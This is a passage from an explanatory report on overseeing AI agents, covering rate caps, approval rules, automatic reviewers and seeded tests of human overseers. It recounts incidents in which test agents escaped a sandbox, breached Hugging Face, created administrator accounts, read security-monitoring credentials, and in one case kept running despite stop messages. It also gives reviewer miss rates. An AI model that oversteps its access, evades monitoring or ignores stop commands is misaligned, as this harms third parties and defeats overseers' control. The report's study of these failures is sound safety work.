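| 16–17 July | No action that bears on detection | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Attacked more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to investigate, link their agents to Hugging Face and begin containment |

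OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the intrusion had ended and more than three weeks after the June alert. The alert came two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face, which was ample time to stop a test. The on-call staff knew which test was responsible but seem to have misjudged how serious the situation was, and information about how much the agents were communicating did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

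The June decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so alerts about scanning may have seemed normal. A company that stopped every such test at the first alert might stop many harmless ones. Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

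Monitoring was also missing. The July alert that led OpenAI to the answer came from the agents' separate attacks on OpenAI's own systems, not from the Hugging Face intrusion. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken even longer. The tests also ran without the automatic review system that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later applied this system to some of the agents' records, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many harmless actions the system would also have flagged, or whether anyone would have responded to the warnings.

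Monitoring tools may need protection too. According to Axios, the agents could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such access might be able to interfere with the alarms, so staff could no longer assume that no alarm meant no problem.

Hugging Face responded faster. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that the first action investigators recovered took place on 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The records contain about 17,600 actions, or roughly one every 20 to 25 seconds over four to five days. Nobody could have reviewed every action around the clock, but Hugging Face could cut off access without doing so.

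War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, presents the incident as a sign that the speed and coordination of agents can outpace oversight. It points out that agents' messages were visible inside OpenAI from May, but that the company did not understand their significance until July. This delay is better evidence that people were slow to understand the messages than that the agents acted too fast. Even if the agents had worked at half the speed, the on-call staff could still have allowed the test to continue.

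Speed did matter once OpenAI began to repair its defences. It changed the shared service on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had found another way through. Stopping everything also took time. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 places where they had exchanged messages, but OpenAI did not shut down the last known version of that model family until 29 July. A deployer that plans for a single stop button should allow for copies of the agent that the button doesn't stop.

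OpenAI took even longer to learn that an agent had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026. It found out only in August, at least six weeks later. The delay shows that monitoring failed, but not whether a person could have prevented the access with better monitoring. If the whole incident took a few seconds, even an immediate alarm would have come too late to stop it, though it could have shortened the aftermath. To find out, investigators would need to know how much time passed between the first visible sign and the access, as well as the date somebody noticed.

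## Safeguards for actions too fast for human intervention

If an AI agent can do serious harm before anyone can respond, its deployer has to limit the harm in advance. In the earlier deletion example, the agent removes 20 records a second and the overseer needs 150 seconds to stop it, so she loses all 1,200 records. If the database limited the agent to 100 deletions a minute, she would lose only 250 records before she stopped it.

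If a system can delete at most r records a minute and people take T minutes to respond, the loss is about r × T records. With a response time of 2.5 minutes, a deployer that could tolerate losing 50 records would need a cap of 20 deletions a minute. A cap also slows legitimate work. A clean-up of 1,200 records that takes one minute without a cap would take 12 minutes at 100 deletions a minute.

A rate cap still depends on somebody responding. If the median response time is 150 seconds and times vary as widely as in the earlier example (σ = 0.8), one response in 20 takes more than about 560 seconds, long enough for the agent to delete over 930 records. If the agent runs overnight with nobody watching, the table is empty after 12 minutes. A cap on total deletions avoids this problem. If the database blocks further deletions after the first 200 until a person approves more, the loss stays at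 200 however long that person takes to respond.

Caps are one of seven common safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The data and tools an agent can reach | Setup work for each task | Somebody grants broad access to save time |
| Caps on amount and rate | The loss per action, per minute or in total | Large legitimate jobs take longer | Many small actions, or many agents, add up |
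| Delay before an irreversible action | Harm that somebody notices during the delay | Correct actions wait too | Nobody looks during the delay |
| Backups and reversal | How long the damage lasts | Storage, and any work done since the last backup | The agent can delete the backup, or the harm is irreversible |
| Separate test environment | Effects on real systems before a review | Building and maintaining a realistic copy | A connection to real systems remains open |
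| Automatic stop | How long a fault continues | Interruptions from false alarms | The fault doesn't match any rule |
| Automatic review | Actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful | Computing time and false alarms | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the agent |

### Permissions and test environments

Under the principle of least privilege, security engineers give a system only the permissions its task requires. CTO Advisor's *Two Escapes, One Problem* describes an agent with broader permissions than it needed. The agent had access to a company's Amazon cloud account to set up some lab work, which it did correctly, but while cleaning up afterwards it also deleted an unrelated storage area that held nothing important. An overseer would have had little chance of interrupting a single deletion, but a login restricted to the lab's own resources would have prevented it.

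Narrow permissions take effort to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated environment for running an agent, as safe but high-maintenance because users have to configure each new capability. The sandbox also has to restrict access to both files and the network. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's argument that an agent restricted in only one of these could use the other to get around the restriction.

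A test environment often needs some outside connection. OpenAI's environment blocked most of the internet but let agents fetch software packages through one server. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, a model that could not open some Google Drive files for a spreadsheet task began probing that server, and agents later took control of it. Many of the recent incidents involved models whose usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so an ordinary office agent is much less likely to behave this way. Still, a deployer should review every connection out of a test environment as it would any other permission.

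Permissions that are narrow enough at the start of a long task may become too broad later. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), faults OpenAI for relying on an assessment from the start of its test. He argues that each change should prompt a reassessment of the model's abilities and tool access, and a new decision on whether to let it continue. A deployer could make this routine by letting permissions expire after each stage of a task.

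### Delays, reversal and automatic stops

A delay gives people time to stop an action that the agent would otherwise finish too quickly. If the database only marks records as deleted and erases them 24 hours later, people have a day to intervene instead of one minute. But someone has to receive and read a notice of the deletion, or the delay only postpones the loss. Delays are also unsuitable for some actions. Customers can wait an hour for a refund, but a bank that waits an hour to block a stolen card could lose more than the delay saves.

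Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that some actions leave none. If an agent emails the customer table to a stranger, restoring the database doesn't delete the stranger's copy. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back but may never get it. Nobody can undo a physical injury. For harms like these, the deployer has to rely on safeguards that work before the action.

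Even reversible damage can become hard to undo if no one notices it before the last clean backup is deleted. If an agent enters wrong addresses for 40 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for 30 days, every remaining backup contains some of the errors. Reversing a long task step by step is also tedious, so the Singapore Consensus cites a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that people can undo together. Such grouping works only in systems the deployer controls.

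Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that automatic stop switches will work well for agents, because designers have to specify the triggers in advance and agents often act in situations nobody foresaw. This objection is strongest against triggers that describe particular faults, since a trigger based on consequences needs less foresight. In the deletion example, a rule that halts the agent after 50 deletions within ten seconds would act after 2.5 seconds, whatever the cause. However, an agent that deleted four records a second would empty the table in five minutes without triggering the rule. A single email with the whole table attached would not trigger it either.

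The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. OpenClaw kept going despite a researcher's messages telling it to stop. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running stop switches on a separate control system that the agent can't alter. Stopping an agent can itself do damage, for instance if it has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. A framework from IBM therefore starts by slowing the agent or cutting off sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. This also makes false alarms less disruptive, so staff have less reason to switch the safeguard off.

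### Which actions need a person's approval

The Singapore Consensus includes a human-oversight principle that ties human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The Consensus also cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

These considerations can be combined in a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, s the share of that loss the deployer could recover afterwards, and c the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake. If a review costs R, including the delay, approval is worthwhile on average when:

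p × L × (1 − s) × c > R

The retailer from the earlier example has 9,900 small refunds a month, of which 36 are wrong by an average of $60, and 100 large refunds, of which four are wrong by an average of $3,000. If a clerk catches three-quarters of the errors and the retailer recovers nothing from the rest, each review prevents an average loss of about 16 cents on a small refund and $90 on a large one. If a review costs $1, the clerk should check the large refunds and leave the small ones to the agent. Even if the retailer could recover half of every overpayment, reviewing a large refund would still prevent an average loss of $45.

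Uncertainty can justify reviewing a small refund. If a customer's email contradicts the order record and one in five such refunds is wrong, reviewing a $60 refund is worth $9, so the agent should hold it for the clerk.

The formula is of little use when nobody can estimate p or sensibly quantify the harm. The deployer can then require approval for every action of that kind or withhold the permission altogether. According to the Singapore Consensus, for example, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

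Agents might also learn when to check in with a person and when to act alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes work by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati at Stanford in which an agent learns this in a cooperative game. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Deployers should therefore add signals that don't depend on the agent's own judgement, such as an unusually large amount or a first-time payment recipient.

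A Mondaq article on agents ranks whole systems by complexity and consequence. It advises companies to begin with personal productivity tools, move on to internal processes, and attempt complex, high-consequence uses last, with a very experienced team. The article overstates the difficulty of oversight when it claims that keeping a person in the loop is now impossible for the most advanced agents. An approval step can hold a payment however complicated the agent is, and the deployer can refuse payments that nobody can explain.

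### Whether ordinary supervision is enough

*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI, argues that organisations can control agents with the methods they already use for employees. Lee was answering a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that companies might have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to competitors. He considers this a false choice because people have always delegated work to others who might pursue their own goals, and organisations have learned to manage the risk by limiting access and reviewing important decisions.

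He argues some of these methods work better on agents than on employees. An employee does many tasks in a week and needs fairly broad access, but a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, give it only the data that task requires, and delete the copy if the result is bad. Software companies also catch mistakes after the work is done by keeping old versions, running automatic tests, having an experienced programmer review changes, and sometimes releasing a change to 1% of users before everyone else.

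The main strength of Lee's argument is that it doesn't require people to be fast. An agent could do a month's work in an hour inside a closed environment, and a person would review the result before it affected anyone. A slow reviewer would delay the company but would not cause harm. One participant in the discussion on Understanding AI adds that people often know things nobody has written down, such as what a customer actually wanted, so consulting them could improve decisions even if the agent were far more intelligent.

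Several failures support his view. The Replit agent and the lab agent both had permissions they did not need. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, takes a similar view of OpenAI's test. Better use of familiar controls would probably have prevented much of the damage in these cases.

Speed is a problem only for actions that lose their value if delayed. One reader gave the example of a bodyguard, who can't pause for a second opinion. Lee agreed that combat is one of the harder cases. He expects armed forces to automate some decisions about individual targets while commanders keep the slower decisions about where to fight and what to attack. Similarly, people at a bank that screens card payments can set limits beforehand and study the results afterwards, but they can't approve each payment.

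Large numbers of agents are harder to deal with. Running more copies of an agent costs little, but people still have to review what they produce. The deployer also needs a cap on all agents combined, because individual caps add up. If 50 agents may each delete 100 records a minute, together they can delete 12,500 in 150 seconds. Lee expects programmers to have more time for reviews as agents take over routine coding, but employers could instead assign the saved time to other work or cut staff.

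Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 employees has an independent 1% chance of misreading a new instruction. On average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If 100 copies of a model all read the instruction the same way, with the same 1% chance of error, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 get it wrong. A manager can retrain or dismiss one employee, but a fault in the model affects every copy. One correction can repair them all, though, and Lee's gradual releases are a good way to find a shared fault before it spreads.

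The incentive to widen permissions is a more serious problem for Lee's argument. While testing Claude Code, Lee himself often didn't understand its permission requests, became annoyed, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the cautious default prevented users from starting a large task and walking away, and that some developers bypassed the checks entirely.

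Lee expects people to learn from such mistakes. Some lawyers got into trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and he says the profession learned to check. But people learn little from experience when harm is rare. Suppose wider permissions save a user $20 a day and carry a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of a $50,000 loss. Over 250 working days, she saves $5,000 at an expected cost of $12,500. Yet 78% of such users would have no loss that year, and would reasonably feel that the wider permissions had worked well. Lawyers also have opponents and judges who look for their errors, whereas a company may never find out that an agent disclosed its data.

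Some readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out. The incidents of 2026 have strengthened this objection by contradicting Lee's claim that an agent in a sandbox can't affect anything outside it, at least for the most capable models in badly isolated environments. His broader case for several layers of control still holds because it doesn't require any one layer to be perfect, but organisations must keep the layers in place even when those controls slow the work. A deployer can make this more likely by requiring someone other than the agent's user to approve wider permissions, and by letting those permissions expire unless somebody renews them.

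### What automatic reviewers change

An automatic reviewer can check an action before it happens, even when the action is too fast for a person to check. The classifier in Claude Code does this, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers did. When a deployer relies on such a reviewer, people decide what it should allow and check whether it follows those rules, instead of judging each action themselves.

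Claude Code users can adjust three groups of rules, according to gu-log (2026), a technology blog. They can list the websites, code repositories and storage that count as internal. They can also change which actions to block, such as destroying data or weakening security, and allow exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as necessary.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use the reviewer. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, which makes business software, still checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. All three keep a fixed rule or a human decision for actions that would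 be hard to undo.

Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they are more useful as examples of good practice than as evidence of how well the reviewer works. Gusto's team found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. This shows that the reviewer intervenes, but not how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions it allowed.

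People who set the rules also have to choose between false alarms and missed harm. Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages, and gu-log reports results for the first stage alone and for both together:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overstepping missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

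Over 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40, but the reviewer then misses two to three times as many real cases of overstepping. This may be sensible for routine programming, where 850 interruptions would tempt users to turn the reviewer off. For an agent with access to medical records, the stricter setting might be better. Someone has to choose the setting and have the authority to change it later. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that organisations often treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise agents. The same could happen to an employee who is responsible for what an agent does but cannot change the reviewer's rules.

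The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the agent. The security company Backslash Security thinks the classifier is almost certainly better than the human approvals it replaces, but asks whether one AI model should guard another. Suppose an agent decides that a database called "customers_test" is a disposable copy, when it actually holds the only current records. A reviewer that sees the same name and instructions could easily draw the same conclusion.

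A low average miss rate can hide mistakes that the agent and the reviewer share. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions. Of these, 800 are careless slips, and the reviewer misses 5% of them, or 40. The other 200 come from misunderstandings that the reviewer tends to share, and it misses 65% of them, or 130. The overall miss rate is 17%, but shared misunderstandings account for more than three-quarters of the missed actions. Running the same reviewer again would probably catch few of those.

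AI systems can also make mistakes when people use them to check what other agents did. After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators had to examine 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the investigators' analysis agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Reconstructing an incident is harder than judging one command, so we can't infer from their performance how often a classifier fails. But these mistakes are a good reason for people to read some of the original records instead of relying on an AI summary.

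Deployers can reduce shared mistakes by giving the reviewer information that the agent didn't have or didn't use. In the database example, the reviewer could check when somebody last changed the records and whether a backup exists. Using a reviewer model from another developer may also help, although models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. For the worst outcomes, a fixed limit is safer than another model's judgment. If the database requires a person's approval to delete more than 200 records, it will block an unapproved deletion even when the agent and the reviewer both classify the records as worthless.

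## Testing human oversight as part of the assessment

Fixed limits and automatic reviewers still leave some decisions to people, so a deployer needs to know how often those people catch mistakes. Policymakers have mostly assumed that human overseers do catch them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court cases. He found no policy that required anyone to test, before deployment, how well people work with the algorithm they are supposed to oversee.

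Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live face-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. A requirement for human oversight can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt.

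Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the system, and later the police chief, blamed the investigators. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency should justify using one at all and show by experiment that the planned oversight works. Developers could start with cheap experiments with members of the public, then test the staff who would oversee the algorithm. The agency would publish its case, obtain approval from the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring the overseers after adoption.

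### Reasons to keep oversight that catches few errors

Green defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. Gaube and colleagues define it more broadly and distinguish three tasks of increasing difficulty: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and combining human and AI judgement to get a better result than either alone. Most of Green's evidence concerns the two harder tasks. It is easier for a supervisor to halt a refund tool that is obviously paying everyone twice than for a judge to spot one bad risk score.

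Oversight can also serve accountability. In The Business Times, Pan argues that banks should measure what a human checkpoint achieves, but adds that it may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. A named approver gives investigators someone to question and a record of the decision. But holding the approver accountable is unfair if they had no real chance of preventing the harm. If a clerk misses most of the errors planted in a test because she has 14 seconds to review each refund, the result is evidence against the manager who set her workload.

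An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that the overseer never had. Green doubts that appeals protect many people, because people have to appeal after the harm is done, and some lack the knowledge or money to do so. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 100 benefit claims, ten people appeal, and reviewers correct eight of the decisions. The reviewers decided 80% of the appeals correctly, but 92 people still have no benefits.

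Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions, and he leaves open how far oversight can improve. One study he cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These are good reasons to keep some forms of oversight, but a deployer still needs to test the form it relies on. Even excellent test results would not resolve Green's other objection, that some systems are unjust however accurately people use them.

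### What to measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still get a perfect score. Researchers could instead watch overseers at work and record whether they detect errors and intervene correctly. Such an experiment is more informative, but it requires specialists and its results may not apply to other settings.

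In a recurring assessment, assessors can use a checklist to find obvious gaps in human oversight, such as a missing stop button, and then test what the checklist can't establish. They can run seeded tests, placing a known error or harmful request in an overseer's normal work to see whether she catches it.

| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seeded errors caught | Plant known errors among ordinary requests | The errors are too easy, or staff recognise them |
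| Share of correct outputs wrongly rejected | Plant requests known to be correct, or recheck a sample of all decisions | The checker makes the same mistake as the overseer |
| Response time | Run unannounced drills and time them from the first visible sign until the system stops | All the drills take place on quiet weekday mornings |
| Whether a stop command works | Try it on a test copy, then on the live system when a pause is safe | Other copies of the agent keep running |
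| Authority and time | Compare the time allowed with the time a proper check takes, and look at what happened after past refusals | Managers describe the policy, not what staff do |

The first two measures should be considered together, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose four of every 1,000 refunds are wrong. One clerk catches 90% of the errors but rejects 30% of correct refunds, while another catches 70% and rejects 2%. Per 1,000 refunds, the stricter clerk catches about one more error and wrongly rejects about 280 more refunds. That might be justified for refunds of $50,000 but would be unreasonable for refunds of $50.

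When errors are common, a deployer can get some evidence of how well reviewers catch them without planting any. The consultancy BCG suggests comparing the error rate from earlier tests with the rate at which reviewers flag outputs. If a system is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers flag only 5% of its outputs, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every flag is correct. The method fails when errors are rare, because careful and careless reviewers alike would then approve nearly all outputs.

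Overseers' authority to refuse an output or stop a system is harder to measure than their speed. BCG describes organisations where reviewers must complete tedious paperwork to challenge an output, or where policy requires them to accept it. Managers may also have efficiency targets that leave no time for a careful check. Assessors should ask overseers when they last refused or stopped something and what happened next. If nobody can remember an example, assessors can run a drill in which the right response is to stop an important job, and see whether staff feel able to do it.

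### What airports have learned

Airport security has used seeded tests for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a system in which a message tells the officer whether she caught or missed the image, or raised an alarm when none had been inserted.

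In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 threat image projection tests on 728 officers at a European airport from 2015 to 2019. About 2.9% of bags contained a projected image. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and officers found 79% of the items.

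Officers who caught more projected images also did better in the covert tests. If an officer's score on projected images was one standard deviation higher, her odds of finding a real item were nearly 50% higher, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But officers caught a larger share of projected images than of real items, so a score of 90% on projected images does not mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats.

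Buser and colleagues also worked out how many tests an individual score requires. They used reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r and assessors make it k times as long, the new reliability is:

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 projected images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the paper recommends at least 0.8, which requires about 170 images according to the formula. If a person overseeing an AI handles 100 requests a day and one of them is a seeded error, she needs about eight working months to see 170 seeded errors.

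The officers' scores rose over the four years, but this doesn't prove that the tests made them better at finding real threats. There was no comparison group without projected images, and some officers may have learned to recognise the pictures. BCG says that telling reviewers about the planted errors they missed is often enough to keep them careful, but gives no data. The airport results support seeded tests as a way to measure oversight much more than as a way to improve it.

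### How many seeded tests are enough

Let m be the true share of errors that overseers miss. The chance that they catch all of n independent seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. If m is 10%, the chance of catching 29 out of 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Catching all 29 therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the other figures in the middle column, and the last column allows for one miss.

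| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The assessors should choose the number of tests and permitted misses beforehand. If they keep adding tests until the result looks good, the confidence level no longer holds.

Showing that oversight is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. If overseers miss five of the first ten seeded errors, the deployer can stop the test, because someone with a 10% miss rate would miss five or more out of ten only about once in 600 attempts. Emergency drills are harder to repeat, so they are better at exposing failure than at proving success. Even three successes in three drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

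The figures in the table also assume that each result is independent of the others. If one careful clerk catches 59 errors, this is good evidence about her, but it says almost nothing about the colleague who works on Sundays. When several people each take b tests, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent tests by dividing the total by:

1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (always the same). Suppose six clerks take ten tests each and ρ is 0.2. The 60 tests provide only about as much information as 21 independent ones. If the clerks miss nothing, the results support a miss rate below about 13%, whereas 60 independent tests would support one below 5%. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, each of the 1,053 testers saw only one command. That design is good for estimating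 a group's average, but it can't identify the weak reviewers.

Tests can also be too similar. Fifty refunds with the same wrong amount mostly show whether staff can spot that one mistake.

The larger problem is that assessors can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Suppose the seeded tests resemble 80% of the serious errors that will occur, and overseers catch 95% of those. Their overall catch rate is 76% if they catch none of the unfamiliar errors, and 95% if they catch those equally often. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate for familiar errors more precise but would not narrow that gap. Assessors can narrow it somewhat by using errors from other organisations' incidents and asking outsiders to invent new ones.

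Some failures have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at once. An assessor can plant a refund for the wrong amount as a test, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a particular loan decision is unfair.

### What to do after a poor result

The right remedy depends on the pattern of failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi) collects proposals from several fields but does not test them, and the earlier research behind them varies greatly in strength.

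| Pattern in the results | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses rise late in a shift | Breaks and rotation | Short interruptions helped in laboratory watch tasks; evidence for AI agents is lacking |
| Misses are high from the start | Fewer requests, with an automatic reviewer for the rest | The reviewer beat people in Anthropic's test, which did not examine whether people improve with fewer requests |
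| Overseers check the wrong things | A better display | Mixed; in the largest redesign by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught no more errors |
| Overseers follow the tool's wrong answers | Record a decision before seeing the tool's | Green cites experiments in which this kind of prompt helped |
| Overseers can no longer do the task | Regular practice without the tool | Plausible, but direct evidence for overseeing agents is lacking |
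| Overseers respond correctly but too late | Narrower permissions, caps or delays | These limit harm without a faster response |

Green notes that training only partly reduces automation bias, though it is an obvious response to almost any bad score. Training makes the most sense when overseers lack a particular piece of knowledge, such as how to stop the agent.

A few of the proposals in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* are new, and the paper labels them as such. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Another is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. Both are worth trying, but deployers shouldn't rely on them yet. The same is true of "guardian agents" that would watch for failing oversight, an idea for which the paper cites a podcast.

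The deployer has to test again after any remedy, and should expect some improvement even if the remedy did nothing. If a clerk scores 20 percentage points below average on a test with a reliability of 0.7, about 30% of that gap is probably bad luck, so on average she would score six points higher next time without any help. The deployer could find out whether rotation works by introducing it for a random half of the team and comparing the two halves.

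If the results stay poor, the deployer can withdraw the tool. Green recommends this when an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections and can't improve it enough. But when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little individual discretion, Green would let the algorithm decide mostly on its own, since too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. A retailer might drop the human check on $10 refunds and keep a firm cap. It should then stop describing those refunds as subject to human approval.

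### Keeping the tests realistic and safe

Overseers who recognise a test may do well on it but badly on the rest of their work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine tests of airport baggage screeners. Buser and colleagues report that officers in an earlier study judged about a third of the test images unrealistic. Test requests planted in the work of a person overseeing an AI system could have similar flaws, such as an impossible order number or an unusual writing style.

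Assessors can create test errors by changing the details of real past errors, and retire any that nearly everyone catches. They can also show staff a mixture of old test errors and real ones and ask which are the tests. If staff do much better than chance, the test scores are probably too high.

Feedback can create a different risk, because an officer who learns that a bag contained no projected image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. When an officer does catch a projected image, the airport system removes it and she must inspect the bag again, since it could contain a real weapon. A refund system should likewise return any genuine request that a seeded one replaced.

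A harmful action planted as a test must be unable to run, even if the overseer approves it. Changing only what appears on the overseer's screen is safer than asking the agent to attempt something dangerous. A second barrier should sit outside the test software. For example, the payment system could reject every order number reserved for tests. Assessors should first try both barriers with a harmless action. Someone who knows about the drill must be able to call it off if a real emergency begins.

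The test records need careful handling too. If the developer trains its model on user approvals, the agent could learn to repeat planted errors that users approved. Counting planted errors as real would also distort the next assessment's error rate.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that test scores can easily become a form of workplace surveillance. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. An overseer who fears a bad score may reject harmless requests or focus on spotting tests. Punishment is especially unfair when the sample is small. Based on the airport figures, a score from 29 tests would have a reliability of only about 0.4, so most of the differences between individuals would be due to chance. A deployer can use those 29 tests, spread across its staff, to judge its oversight as a whole, but it shouldn't use them to decide whom to discipline.
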